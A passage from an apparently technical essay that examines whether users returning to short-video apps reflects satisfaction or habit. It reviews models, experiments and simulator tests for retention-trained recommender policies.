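RLUR's critic can credit a list for strengthening a habit only if the user's state at the next visit reflects the change. That state includes the user's profile, usage statistics and responses in the previous three requests. If none of these distinguishes a user with a bus-stop routine from one without, the critic gives both the same estimate at the start of the next visit, so the benefit of a stronger habit can't affect the estimate for the list that helped build it. The policy would then learn only from the next gap and choose feed A, as if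 its discount factor were 0. Usage statistics might well reveal a routine, for example through the number of active days, but Cai and colleagues don't say which statistics they use beyond feedback counts and the like.

The live results are also inconclusive. RLUR's lead grew slowly over the first 80 days, which could have happened because users were gradually forming habits or because the policy kept learning which videos they value.

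## Does coming back show that real users were satisfied?

Coming back sometimes shows that users were satisfied. It is better evidence of satisfaction than staying for a long time if people scroll on impulse but open an app on purpose. But evidence from real users suggests that habit and social pressure also bring people back. A return is therefore a stronger sign of satisfaction from an occasional visitor who has been away for days than from someone who opens the app many times a day.

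### Opening the app and failing to close it

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model opening an app separately from continuing to scroll. Each user has an impulsive side, which reacts to the current video, and a deliberate side, which looks ahead. The deliberate side decides whether to open the app, and they take its preferences to be what the user really wants. After each video, the impulsive side keeps scrolling with probability $p$, whatever the deliberate side prefers. They call $p$ the content's "moreishness", like that of crisps people keep eating after they have had enough.

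The deliberate side gets an average value of $\bar v$ from each video while it is still interested, and its interest survives each video with probability $q$. Every video also costs $W$, the value of what the user could have done instead. On average she watches $1/(1-q)$ videos that she wants and then $p/(1-p)$ more that she doesn't, so the net value of a visit is

$$\frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

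If this is negative, she doesn't open the app.

Suppose Mei wants ten videos on average ($q = 0.9$) and each is worth 1.5 to her. In the table's third column, $W$ is always 1. In the last column, $W$ varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, because she has better things to do on some days than on others. These numbers are illustrative.

| Moreishness $p$ | Videos per visit | Net value of a visit | Share of days she visits |
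|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 86% |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 57% |
| 0.9 | 19 | −4 | 29% |

As $p$ rises from 0 to 0.8, Mei's visits get 40% longer and lose 80% of their net value. A company that judged its videos by session length would think it was improving them. If $W$ were always 1, she would keep visiting until $p$ passed about 0.83 and then quit abruptly, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when a platform can change only $p$, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with a net value of zero.

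The last column supports using return as a signal. Mei visits on fewer days as her visits become less worthwhile, even though each one is longer. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms look at the number of active users as well as session length. Long sessions with fewer active users would suggest that the content keeps people on the platform without doing them much good.

A single return shows much less. With $W$ at 1, Mei comes back whether a visit is worth 5 or 1, so her return shows only that she expected the visit to beat the alternative. She might also come back because she hasn't got what she came for. Kleinberg and colleagues mention instructional videos stretched into a long series when one short video would have been enough. If the tap repair video were split into ten daily parts, Mei would deliberately return nine times but still rather have had the short version.

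The argument assumes that the deliberate side decides whether to visit and correctly forecasts how long the impulsive side will stay. Kleinberg and colleagues give the exception of people who come across videos embedded on other platforms without deciding to visit. A notification or Mei's routine at the bus stop could have the same effect. If she opened the app without deciding to, the last column would be 100% in every row. Habits also can't form in this model, because its users don't change. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation to future work.

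### Returns that fade and returns that last

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, don't assume that every return is deliberate. They assume instead that an impulsive visit affects later visits only briefly, while a useful one has a longer effect. Their model is a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. The rate at which a user opens the app at time $t$ is

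$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_k < t} \left( m_k\,\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t_k)} + u_k\,\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t_k)} \right).$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant base rate and $t_k$ is the time of an earlier visit. That visit directly triggers $m_k$ further visits on average through its moreishness and $u_k$ through its utility. The decay rate $\beta_1$ is larger than $\beta_2$, so the impulsive effect fades faster.

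As an example, we compare a gripping visit ($m = 0.4$, $u = 0.1$) with a useful one ($m = 0.1$, $u = 0.4$), assuming that the impulsive effect halves about every eight hours and the useful effect about every week.

| Visit | Extra visits within one day | Extra visits from then to day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gripping | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Useful | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The gripping visit and the useful visit each trigger an average of half a visit in the long run. A return-time reward favours the gripping visit because it brings nearly three times as many returns on the first day. The method of Agarwal and colleagues gives the useful visit more credit because its returns continue for longer. Two systems that learn from returns can therefore rank the same two visits in opposite order.

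To estimate $m$ and $u$, the method describes each visit by the average features of its videos. It then finds the two sets of preferences, one for moreishness and one for utility, that best explain when each user came back. The recommender ranks videos by the estimated utility alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the timing of visits is enough to separate moreishness from utility. On synthetic data, their ranking gave users much more utility than ranking by engagement did. Because the users were synthetic, this result shows only that the method can work if people behave as the model assumes.

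The obvious problem is that people may come back out of habit. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour, in which someone's presence on the app may have little to do with her experience there. A bus-stop routine that Mei already had would cause little error, since a constant routine can go into the base rate. But if the recommendations had helped to build the routine, its effect would outlast any impulse and the method would count it as utility. This is why the habit-forming feed in the illustrative model above would look useful.

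Late returns can also make good videos look bad. In the model from *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, a user's rate of use rises when the utility of what she watches exceeds a natural decay, and falls when it doesn't. Her interest is a separate variable that falls with heavy use. If Mei watched excellent videos all weekend, she might stay away on Monday because her interest had fallen. A recommender that ignored this effect would treat her absence as evidence that the videos were bad.

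### What experiments on phone use show

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran a randomized experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some of them to spend less time on social media and similar apps for about three weeks, and gave some a tool for setting their own daily limits. The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day while they lasted. Use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. The tool cut use by 22 minutes a day, though nobody was paid to set limits.

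About a third of the reduction in app use remained after the payments stopped. If people used these apps only as much as each visit was worth to them, use should have recovered immediately. Allcott and colleagues interpret the lasting reduction as habit, which makes today's use depend on yesterday's. This is plausible, though some people may have found that they missed the apps less than they expected and deliberately used them less.

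Allcott and colleagues estimate, using a model fitted to these results, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This is strong evidence against assuming that people value all the time they spend, but weaker evidence about returns. The figure covers total use and doesn't separate opening an app too often from staying too long. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people who open an app only on purpose still stay too long, and they too would want a tool that limits their time.

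Even a deliberate return doesn't show that people are glad the app exists. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) offered college students money to deactivate their accounts for four weeks in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. Users wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram if other students stayed. Yet they would have paid an average of $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

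These students have a good reason to come back, because being absent while their friends are present is worse than being there. In the earlier model, their friends' use lowers $W$. At a moreishness of 0.75, Mei stays away if $W$ is 1.2 and visits if it is 1, even though the videos are the same. This effect matters most when an app's overall return rate is used to argue that people like it. It matters less when comparing two recommendation policies, since both groups have friends on the app, unless one policy draws more attention to what friends are doing.

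Regulators can also treat frequent app opening as a warning sign. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the EU's Digital Services Act. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender as addictive features, and said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how often people open the app. TikTok had the right to reply before the Commission made a final decision.

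### More returns with less viewing

*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* studies people who start on something that looks interesting and carry on after realizing they don't want it. The researchers call this tolerance. They recruited people through a Chinese community for software developers and collected 5,556 valid responses to one survey and 2,879 to another. In the later survey, 59% said they felt frustrated or annoyed, or felt they had wasted their time, when they spent a long time on a recommendation and then found it uninteresting. And 70% said they would eventually stop using a platform where this kept happening.

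Saying you would quit an app that constantly disappoints you is easier than quitting it, so people may not act on such answers, and their disappointment may not show up in returns. Mei, for example, skipped nearly everything on Tuesday but came back on Wednesday.

The researchers therefore also looked at logs from the shopping site Taobao and from Kuaishou. People who had more tolerance in one week were more likely to be less active the next. The Taobao result is weak, because the researchers measured tolerance by the number of items a person clicked without buying or saving them, and activity by the number of items clicked. Anyone who clicks unusually often one week will score high on tolerance and probably click less the week after, even if nothing annoyed them. The Kuaishou measure, the share of each video that a person watched, avoids most of this problem, though falling interest in the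 app could explain both the shorter views and the later drop in activity.

The best evidence in the paper is a live experiment on a Chinese video platform. The platform's ranking model had counted every click as a sign of interest. In the experiment, if someone clicked on a video but watched a smaller share of it than usual, the click counted as a negative signal for two test groups and as a weak positive signal for two others. Each group had 80,000 users, and each test lasted seven days.

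| Test group | A click followed by a short view counts as | Change in next-day retention | Change in time on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| 2 | Negative | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| 3 | Weak positive | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| 4 | Weak positive | +0.58% | −1.77% |

The retention gains are uncertain. The daily changes range from −1.82% to +2.70%, and their simple averages differ slightly from the stated ones (0.63%, 0.37%, 0.18% and 0.78%). With that much variation, none of the four results is convincing alone. They are more convincing together, because retention rose on 21 of the 28 days and the average change across all 28 was +0.49%, about two and a half times its standard error if the days are independent.

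In three of the four groups, people came back more and spent less time. This combination is unusual, because the retention methods described earlier mostly raised time spent by more than they raised retention. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues predicts it when content becomes less moreish. In the table of Mei's visits, lowering $p$ from 0.8 to 0.5 shortens a visit from 14 videos to 11 and raises the share of days she visits from 57% to 86%.

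The researchers think the shorter viewing time may reflect less wasted effort. They could be right, but they acknowledge that they didn't measure satisfaction or regret. The experiment therefore shows that retention and viewing time don't always change together, but not which of them tracks satisfaction. The new labels can also be wrong about a visit. Chang and colleagues point out that a short watch can mean the viewer was quickly satisfied. If Mei had closed the tap video as soon as she saw which washer to buy, her short watch would have counted against the video.

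*WATCHLENS* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a small experiment in which session length changed a great deal. Thirty university students used a short-video site for four days. When a student chose a video from the main feed, further recommendations appeared beside it. For two days these came from the same category as the current video, and for the other two they came evenly from five categories. Half the students saw the similar videos first, and the other half saw the varied ones first.

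| Median per student | Varied videos | Similar videos |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time per session | 700 s | 1,079 s |
| Videos per session | 23 | 25 |
| Watch time per video | 34.0 s | 44.8 s |

Similar videos raised watch time per session by 54%, mostly because students watched each video for longer. A RecSim user with a time budget would behave this way if the similar videos were more satisfying. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, sessions could be longer because the videos were either better or more moreish. Kim and Lee report no survey results that could be used to tell these explanations apart, although their software can show surveys between sessions.

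The students' return doesn't settle the question either, because the study required them to come back on the second day and use the site for at least 20 minutes a day. They also left the site at nearly the same rate, after 2.5% of watch-page visits with similar videos and 3.0% with varied ones. Kim and Lee did show that changing only the recommendations can lengthen real sessions, as RecSim's builders assumed. But their experiment provides no evidence that longer sessions lead users to return sooner.

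### Asking people

If neither viewing time nor return reliably measures satisfaction, platforms can ask users directly. Bakhshi and colleagues' *Retentive Relevance* survey asks people whether they would come back to the platform for more content like a particular item. Their answers predicted next-day retention better than engagement or answers to other survey questions did. The advantage was largest for people with little history on the platform.

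This supports part of the case for return, because if stated intentions predict who comes back, at least some returns are deliberate. But the survey can't show that people who come back are satisfied, because some people return without intending to. The survey question is also worded in terms of coming back, so someone who was delighted by the tap video but has no other taps to fix would truthfully say that she won't come back for more.

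Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they want to spend on a platform and comparing the answer with how long they stay. In their model, the difference can be used to calculate the content's moreishness, $p$. If people want ten videos and watch fourteen, the number of unwanted videos is $p/(1-p) = 4$, so $p$ is 0.8. The same question would show whether Mei wanted to spend all 55 minutes on the platform on Wednesday or stayed longer than she wanted. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimizing unwanted viewing, because people who never open the app also have none.

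They also propose comparing satisfaction across sessions of different lengths. Satisfaction that first rises with length and then falls would suggest valuable but moreish content. Suggesting a break is another test that needs no survey. If many people leave as soon as they see the suggestion, they were probably continuing on impulse.

Few people answer surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't. The YouTube Shorts model by Chang and colleagues, which also draws on behaviour, separates how actively people respond to a video from whether the response is positive or negative. Its final ranking score omits the activity part, because a strong tendency to respond isn't evidence of liking something. Return visits are limited in the same way, because they can show that an app has a strong hold on someone without showing whether she is happy about it.

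### Which users, and after how long?

For people who already come every day, next-day retention contains almost no information about satisfaction. Suppose each of Mei's ten wanted videos were worth 2.5 instead of 1.5. With $W$ at 1, raising moreishness from 0 to 0.8 would cut the net value of a visit from 15 to 11, but she would still visit every day. Her visits could get much worse before retention changed. The number of times she opens the app each day might change sooner, but it would also respond to boredom, notifications and waiting for a bus.

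Occasional visitors are more informative, because their decision could go either way. If Mei opens the app on half of all days, a modest fall in its value to her will keep her away on some days when she would otherwise have opened it. But her absence is informative only if she has a use for the app on most days. Someone who uses an app only when something breaks may stay away for two months because the last repair worked.

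The length of the absence matters too. A return within hours may just continue the previous visit, as when Mei wants to see who answered her comment. After several days, an impulse should have worn off, and she is more likely to return for something she expects to enjoy or use. Agarwal and colleagues assume this difference in timing and haven't measured it on a real platform. Waiting longer doesn't remove habit either. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, past use still affected present use three to six weeks after the payments stopped.

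These limits help interpret RLUR's live test, which Cai and colleagues treat as showing a gain in satisfaction. The extra openings by people who would have used the app that day anyway are the weakest evidence of satisfaction. The gain in daily users is better evidence because it includes people who would otherwise have stayed away that day, though habit could have contributed to it.

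## How can a retention simulator, and a policy trained in it, be tested?

A retention simulator has to match how often people leave and return, and it has to predict how those rates change when the recommendations change. A developer can check the match against logs, but checking the prediction requires an experiment that randomly assigns recommendations to users. KuaiSim's published tests check neither the match nor the prediction for returns. Kuaishou ran the same two methods in a simulator and on its live app, and the simulated gain in retention was 58 to 100 times the live gain.

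### Two simulators that fit the same log

Suppose half the users in a log respond well to their videos, with an average reward of 0.7, and return the next day 80% of the time. The other half have an average reward of 0.3 and return 40% of the time. One simulator sets the return probability to 0.1 plus the user's average reward. Another gives each user a fixed probability, 0.8 or 0.4, whatever videos they see. Both match the return rates in the log. If a new policy raises everyone's reward by 0.1, the first simulator predicts that retention will rise from 60% to 70%, and the second predicts no change.

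Looking at individual users helps only a little. If Mei tends to return sooner after visits she enjoys more, the videos may be the reason, but having more free time one week could also make her enjoy the videos more and open the app more often.

Logs can still rule out bad simulators with little effort. A developer can keep some users out of the training data and compare their behaviour with the simulator's predictions. If the simulator predicts a 60% chance of a next-day return for a group of visits, users should return the next day after about 60% of them. The simulator should also reproduce the share of users who leave after each request, the spread of return times among active and occasional users, and the tendency of one quick return to follow another.

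A simulator that passes these checks may still fail with a new policy. *ConvApparel* (2026), which studies simulated shoppers who talk to a recommender, proposes "counterfactual validation", which tests whether simulated users react realistically to a system that behaves differently from the one behind their training data. *From Plausible to Causal* (2026) sets a similar standard for simulated online communities: simulated outcome rates should be close to the real ones both with and without an intervention. Otherwise, any causal claim holds only in the simulated world. *Autonomous Information Seeking* recommends calibrating against the effects measured in online experiments, and warns that a simulator can improve a recommender's accuracy scores while misrepresenting real users.

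In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for clicks. They took two ranking policies that a large shopping platform had already compared in a live test, and ran each on a separate group of 5,000 simulated shoppers. They divided the simulated difference in click rate by the live one, so a perfect simulator would score 100%. The table shows this score beside each simulator's error in the overall click rate, which was measured separately on single visits and on series of visits.

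| Simulator | Click-rate error, single visits | Click-rate error, series of visits | Share of the live effect reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop-R1 | 0.028 | 0.091 | 16% |
| Customer-R1 | 0.023 | 0.041 | 19% |
| AlignUSER | 0.105 | 0.049 | 2% |
| STA | 0.108 | 0.010 | 30% |
| OPTD, the team's own | 0.003 | 0.036 | 71% |

STA matches the click rate best over series of visits but reproduces less than a third of the policy effect. On single visits, Customer-R1's error is about a fifth of STA's, but it reproduces less of the effect than STA does. Two general-purpose language models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overestimate the effect, producing 158% and 215% of the live effect. The comparison covers only one pair of policies and gives no margins of error, so the simulators might rank differently with another pair. It still shows that a simulator can match average behaviour well and predict the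 effect of a policy change poorly.

Nobody has published the same comparison for retention, and it would need many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ in a return rate $p$, a common rule of thumb requires about

$$\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

people in each group. At a retention of 75%, a difference of 0.053 percentage points takes over ten million people per group if the developer looks at one day's returns. A difference of one percentage point takes 30,000. It would therefore be much easier to validate a simulator on two policies that differ a lot, such as the usual ranking and one with many random videos. The drawback is that some people would get worse recommendations for the sake of the test, and a simulator that predicts a large effect correctly may still miss a small one.

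### What KuaiSim's own tests cover

Zhao and colleagues rebuilt four other simulators on the KuaiRand data and compared them with KuaiSim. They measured how well each simulator predicts clicks, and they trained a policy in each with the same reinforcement-learning method, DDPG.

| Simulator | AUC for clicks | Requests per session | Average reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecoGym | 0.6729 | 13.55 | 0.535 | 7.194 |
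| RecSim | 0.6842 | 14.05 | 0.588 | 9.347 |
| Virtual-Taobao | 0.6866 | 14.45 | 0.646 | 9.570 |
| RL4RS | 0.6929 | 14.39 | 0.640 | 9.235 |
| KuaiSim | 0.7234 | 14.86 | 0.679 | 10.081 |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher click probability to a randomly chosen video that was clicked than to one that wasn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. KuaiSim's AUC is about 0.72, moderately better than its rivals' 0.67 to 0.69. The test covers only clicks because some of the rivals simulate nothing else, so it doesn't measure how well KuaiSim models users leaving and coming back.

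AUC also depends only on the order of the probabilities. A model that predicts 10% and 20% for two videos gets the same AUC as one that predicts 60% and 70%. A good AUC therefore doesn't rule out the unrealistically frequent responses in the modified KuaiSim runs described earlier. This matters a great deal in a simulator where responses affect when people leave and return.

The scores of the trained policies are hard to interpret as a test of the whole simulator because Zhao and colleagues don't state in which environment they scored the policies. *Online simulator for RL-based recommendation*, the guide to the code, lists a separate DDPG training script for each simulator but doesn't make this clear either. KuaiSim's row is almost identical to DDPG's result in KuaiSim's own benchmark (14.89 requests and a total reward of 10.087), so the policy trained in KuaiSim was very probably scored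 there too.

If all five policies were scored in KuaiSim, the one trained there had an advantage, and a policy trained in a poor simulator would likewise have won there. If each policy was scored in the simulator that trained it, a higher reward may only mean that the simulator's users are easier to please. Neither comparison supports the conclusion that KuaiSim matches the real environment better. Scoring every policy in every simulator would at least have revealed the advantage of testing a policy where it was trained. In RecSim's row, requests multiplied by average reward give 8.3, well below the stated total of 9.3, whereas the other rows agree to within 3%.

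The policies' scores cover single sessions, so they don't involve the return module. They do involve the leave module, but they only measure how long simulated users stay, with no real session length for comparison. As a rough comparison, simulated users make 14 or 15 requests per session, while the processed log has about six videos per session. Real sessions were probably longer than that because the log omits many videos, but a patience counter set by hand gives no reason to expect simulated sessions to match real ones in length.

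Zhao and colleagues also describe their results as stable when they change the limit on requests per session or the number of videos per list, each from 5 to 30. In the conference version, TD3's plotted return times range from about 3.55 to 3.85 days across session limits and from about 3.55 to 3.7 days across list sizes. As in the preprint, the session limit makes more difference than the choice between RLUR and CEM. Lists of 20 worked best, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to longer lists distracting users and testing their patience. KuaiSim's published equations contain no such effect, though real people may well react that way. In those equations, a longer list can lower the reward only by including weaker or more similar videos.

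The most useful missing test is a check of the return model on held-out data, which would be easy to run. The code guide describes training the model on pairs of a session summary and the day the user came back. Zhao and colleagues could have kept some of these pairs out of training and reported how well the model predicted the return day. They did tune the global bias to the logged return times, but a fit to the data used for tuning is weak evidence that the model predicts well.

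KuaiRand's random insertions could also provide a limited test of whether better lists bring people back. Kuaishou made 1,186,059 insertions, about 43 per person, according to Zhao and colleagues' supplement. Suppose that 10% of sessions' final lists contain a random video, and that it lowers the list's average reward by 0.05. With KuaiSim's setting of $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, those users should be 2.5 percentage points less likely to return the next day. Across 246,738 sessions, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.3 points, so a 2.5-point drop should be visible. A dull random video may itself make people leave, which complicates the comparison of final lists. The test could reveal a value of $\lambda_1$ that is far too high, but it couldn't show what a completely different policy would do.

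### Simulated and live gains

Cai and colleagues tested RLUR against CEM both in their KuaiRand simulator and on the live app, so the simulated and live results can be roughly compared. The first two rows of the table cover the two possible interpretations of the live gain in next-day retention. The last row shows visit frequency, calculated from mean return times in the simulator and taken from app openings in the live test.

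| Measure | Gain in the simulator | Gain on the live app | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention, if the live figure is relative | 5.3% | 0.053% | 100 |
| Retention, if the live figure is in percentage points | 3.1 points | 0.053 points | 58 |
| Visit frequency | 7.6% | 0.45% | 17 |

KuaiSim's later benchmark shows a similar simulated gain in retention, 6.1%. Both simulators' figures are much larger than the gain a developer should expect with real users.

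Some of this difference may have causes other than simulator error. On the live app, CEM was adjusting an already well-developed recommender, which may have left little room for improvement. Retention in the simulator started at 58.7%, well below the live rates that Xue and colleagues found, so it had more room to rise. The populations differ too, because KuaiRand covers only a filtered group of users. The simulated figures are averages over sessions, so frequent visitors count more often, whereas a live retention rate normally counts each user once per day. Visit frequency is also measured differently, because the simulator ignores extra visits on the same day.

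The remaining explanation is that simulated users depend too much on their recommendations. A real user's return also depends on work, friends and notifications, which both policies leave unchanged. In KuaiSim's formula, RLUR's 3.5-point lead in retention in the later benchmark corresponds to a final list whose reward is 0.07 higher, if nothing else changes. For the same improvement to raise retention by 0.053 points, $\lambda_1$, the weight on that reward, would have to be about 0.008 instead of 0.5. This shows how much the forecast depends on $\lambda_1$, which nobody has measured, though 0.008 isn't an estimate of its true value, given all the other differences.

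The simulator ranked RLUR above CEM, as the live test did. If a developer only needs to pick the better of two policies, a simulator that greatly exaggerates effects can still be useful. But a random guess would also have been right half the time, and Cai and colleagues didn't test TD3 live because its training was unstable. Testing more pairs of policies both in the simulator and live would show whether the simulator's rankings are reliable.

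### A test for habit-seeking

Even a simulator that predicted returns perfectly wouldn't show whether a policy had earned them through satisfaction or habit. To find out how a policy behaves under each explanation, a developer could build one simulator for each and train the policy in both. No published work on these retention methods reports such a test, but it needs only standard tools:

1. Start with the same model of clicks and likes and the same rule for ending a session, so that only the return rule differs.
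2. In the satisfaction simulator, make the return probability depend on how worthwhile recent visits were. In the habit simulator, make it depend on a habit strength that grows with prompted visits, as in the two-feed model above.
3. Adjust both return rules until they match the same held-out logs equally well, for occasional users as well as active ones. If only one can match them, the logs already count against the other.
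4. Give every video a hidden value to the user and a hidden strength as a prompt. Include videos on which the two conflict, and take the values from survey answers where they exist.
5. Train the same policy in both simulators, with the same reward, inputs and discount factor. Train a second policy on immediate engagement alone for comparison.
6. Record each user's satisfaction after every visit, without ever showing it to either policy.

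The developer then compares satisfaction under the return-trained policy with satisfaction under the engagement-trained one.

| Satisfaction simulator | Habit simulator | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | With these videos, the reward favours satisfaction under both explanations |
| Higher | Lower | The reward helps users only if satisfaction is what brings them back |
| Higher | Unchanged | Check habit strength: if it rose, habit-building had no cost here; if not, the policy didn't learn it |
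| Lower | Lower | Habit isn't the main problem; the policy may be keeping people up late, for example |

The second row is the most worrying because it would mean that the policy builds habits at the expense of satisfaction whenever habits bring users back, and that the logs can't show whether they do. The third row could be misleading if the policy's inputs don't reveal a user's routine or if the policy's discount factor is too low, so the developer should repeat the test with richer inputs and several discount factors. The hidden values are also assumptions, so the result is more trustworthy if it holds for several sets of values.

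*SimRec* (2026), which studies a shopping assistant that asks questions before it recommends, illustrates why one simulator isn't enough. When Kimi-K2.6 replaced the language model that played the shopper, one accuracy measure rose by 0.78 percentage points and another fell by 1.66. With GLM-5.1 as the shopper, all three measures improved. The paper notes that these differences don't show which simulated shopper is more realistic.

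After training, the developer removes the feed's prompts, keeps the value of the videos the same and checks who still comes back. The table shows what would happen to a user whose daily return probability was 0.68 before the prompts were removed. The habit row uses feed B from the two-feed model. In the last row, prompts bring the user back directly, without forming a habit.

| What brings her back | First return | Fifth return | Tenth return | In the long run |
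|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Habit | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Prompts themselves | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

To distinguish satisfaction from habit, an interruption would have to continue past the next return and last several visits, which may take weeks for someone who comes rarely.

Returns that persist without the app's prompts don't prove satisfaction either, because they may come from a habit, such as Mei's bus-stop routine. To tell the two apart, a further step restores the prompts and lowers the value of the videos instead. Returns that depend on satisfaction should soon fall, while habitual returns should continue for some time. This harms no one in a simulator, but it would be hard to justify doing deliberately to real people.

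In the simulators, these results follow from equations the developer wrote, so they show what a policy has learned to exploit but nothing about real users. A live test could switch off notifications for a random half of the users under each of two policies. If the return-trained policy's lead disappeared at once among users without notifications, its extra returns came from the notifications. If the lead faded over weeks, habit would be the likelier explanation. If it lasted, satisfaction or a routine tied to the user's surroundings would be more likely, and surveying both halves would help distinguish the two. The company would lose some visits during the test, and it couldn't easily remove prompts that are part of the videos, such as cliffhangers.

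### Changing what the policy is trained on

If a policy turns out to seek habits, a developer can change its reward. One proposal is to learn the reward from human preferences, as developers do for chatbots. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *PrefRec*, apply this to long-term engagement. A teacher compares two stretches of user behaviour, each 100 requests long, and picks the better one. A neural network then learns a reward $\hat r$ for every request, such that the teacher's choices become probable:

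$$P(\text{1 preferred to 0}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_0}+e^{R_1}},$$

where $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the sums of $\hat r$ over the two stretches. If they are 2 and 3, the teacher should prefer stretch 1 with a probability of 73%. The policy trains on $\hat r$, so nobody has to write a formula for how much each list contributed.

In the experiments, however, the teacher is a program that gives higher scores to deeper sessions and faster returns. For returns, it divides the user's average return time by the latest one, rounds down and limits the result to 5. Someone who usually returns after 12 hours scores 3 for coming back after four. The learned reward is therefore a return-time reward in another form. As a side effect, irregular returns can score higher than regular ones with the same average return time. A user who always returns after 12 hours scores 1 each time, while one whose gaps alternate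 between 2 and 22 hours scores 5 and 0, an average of 2.5.

In an estimate from reweighted logs, PrefRec scored 1.77 on visit frequency, compared with 1.14 for the best competing method. The experiments did not include a live test, judgements from users or a comparison with a policy trained directly on the program's scores. They support the training method but not the idea that human preferences lead to more satisfying recommendations.

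Using real people as teachers wouldn't necessarily help. Xue, Sun and colleagues suggest crowdsourcing, and they expect the teacher to prefer a user who visits more and more often, which they take as a sign of satisfaction. A stranger reading Mei's log would prefer Wednesday to Monday for the same reason. Mei herself would have to make the comparison, for example by choosing which of two weeks on the app had been more worthwhile. At half a minute each, the 20,000 comparisons in the experiment would take about 170 hours, which a large company could easily pay for. But people may remember a week mainly by its best moments, and a policy can exploit errors in a learned reward by choosing videos whose reward is too high.

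A survey term is more direct. The developer trains a model to predict whether people would say a visit was worth it, and adds the prediction, multiplied by a weight, to the return-time reward. In the two-feed model, with a discount factor of 0.95, feed B's total waiting time is 5.3 days shorter than feed A's. Feed A is more satisfying by 0.4 per visit, which adds up to $0.4/(1-0.95) = 8$ over all future visits. A policy that has to choose one feed will therefore choose A only if the weight is more than $5.3/8$, or about 0.67 days of waiting per unit of satisfaction. If the survey model predicts only half of the difference in satisfaction between the feeds, the weight has to be twice as large. Surveys also interrupt people, and the model will be least reliable for users who rarely answer.

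Constrained reinforcement learning maximizes one quantity while keeping others above a floor, so a developer doesn't have to trade satisfaction against return time at a fixed rate. In *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023) used it at Kuaishou to maximize watch time without sacrificing likes, follows and shares. They report live gains in both watch time and interactions, and Kuaishou launched the method. But these quantities all measure engagement, so Mei's Wednesday visit would satisfy every constraint. To protect satisfaction, a developer would need to set a floor on survey answers.

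The usual way to enforce several floors is to give each a penalty weight and search for the right combination, which is slow because every trial requires training a new policy. Cai, Xue and colleagues instead train one policy for each secondary goal and keep the main policy close to all of them. Suppose the policy trained for likes chooses list 1 with probability 0.8 and list 2 with probability 0.2, while list 2 has an advantage of 1 in watch time. With likes as the only secondary goal, their formula multiplies 0.2 by $e^{1/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the constraint, and rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. The main policy then chooses list 2 with probability 0.40 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.65 at $\lambda = 0.5$. The method saves a lot of training, but staying close to a policy that is good for likes doesn't guarantee any particular number of likes.

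Even a strict floor can fail some users if it applies to the average. With a floor of 0.6 on average satisfaction, a policy could show feed A to half the users and feed B to the other half, since 0.8 and 0.4 average 0.6. Separate floors for different groups would make this harder but would need enough survey answers from each.

The easiest remedy is to lower the discount factor, which reduces the policy's incentive to build habits. In Cai and colleagues' simulator, lowering it from 0.9 to 0 reduced next-day retention from 0.601 to 0.596 and lengthened the mean return time by about an hour. These losses are small, but the simulator's users may not form habits at all. Lowering the discount factor also doesn't prevent the immediate prompting and clickbait discussed earlier. The two-simulator test could show whether it improves satisfaction in the habit simulator, and how much satisfaction it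 loses in the satisfaction simulator, where planning ahead would have helped the user.
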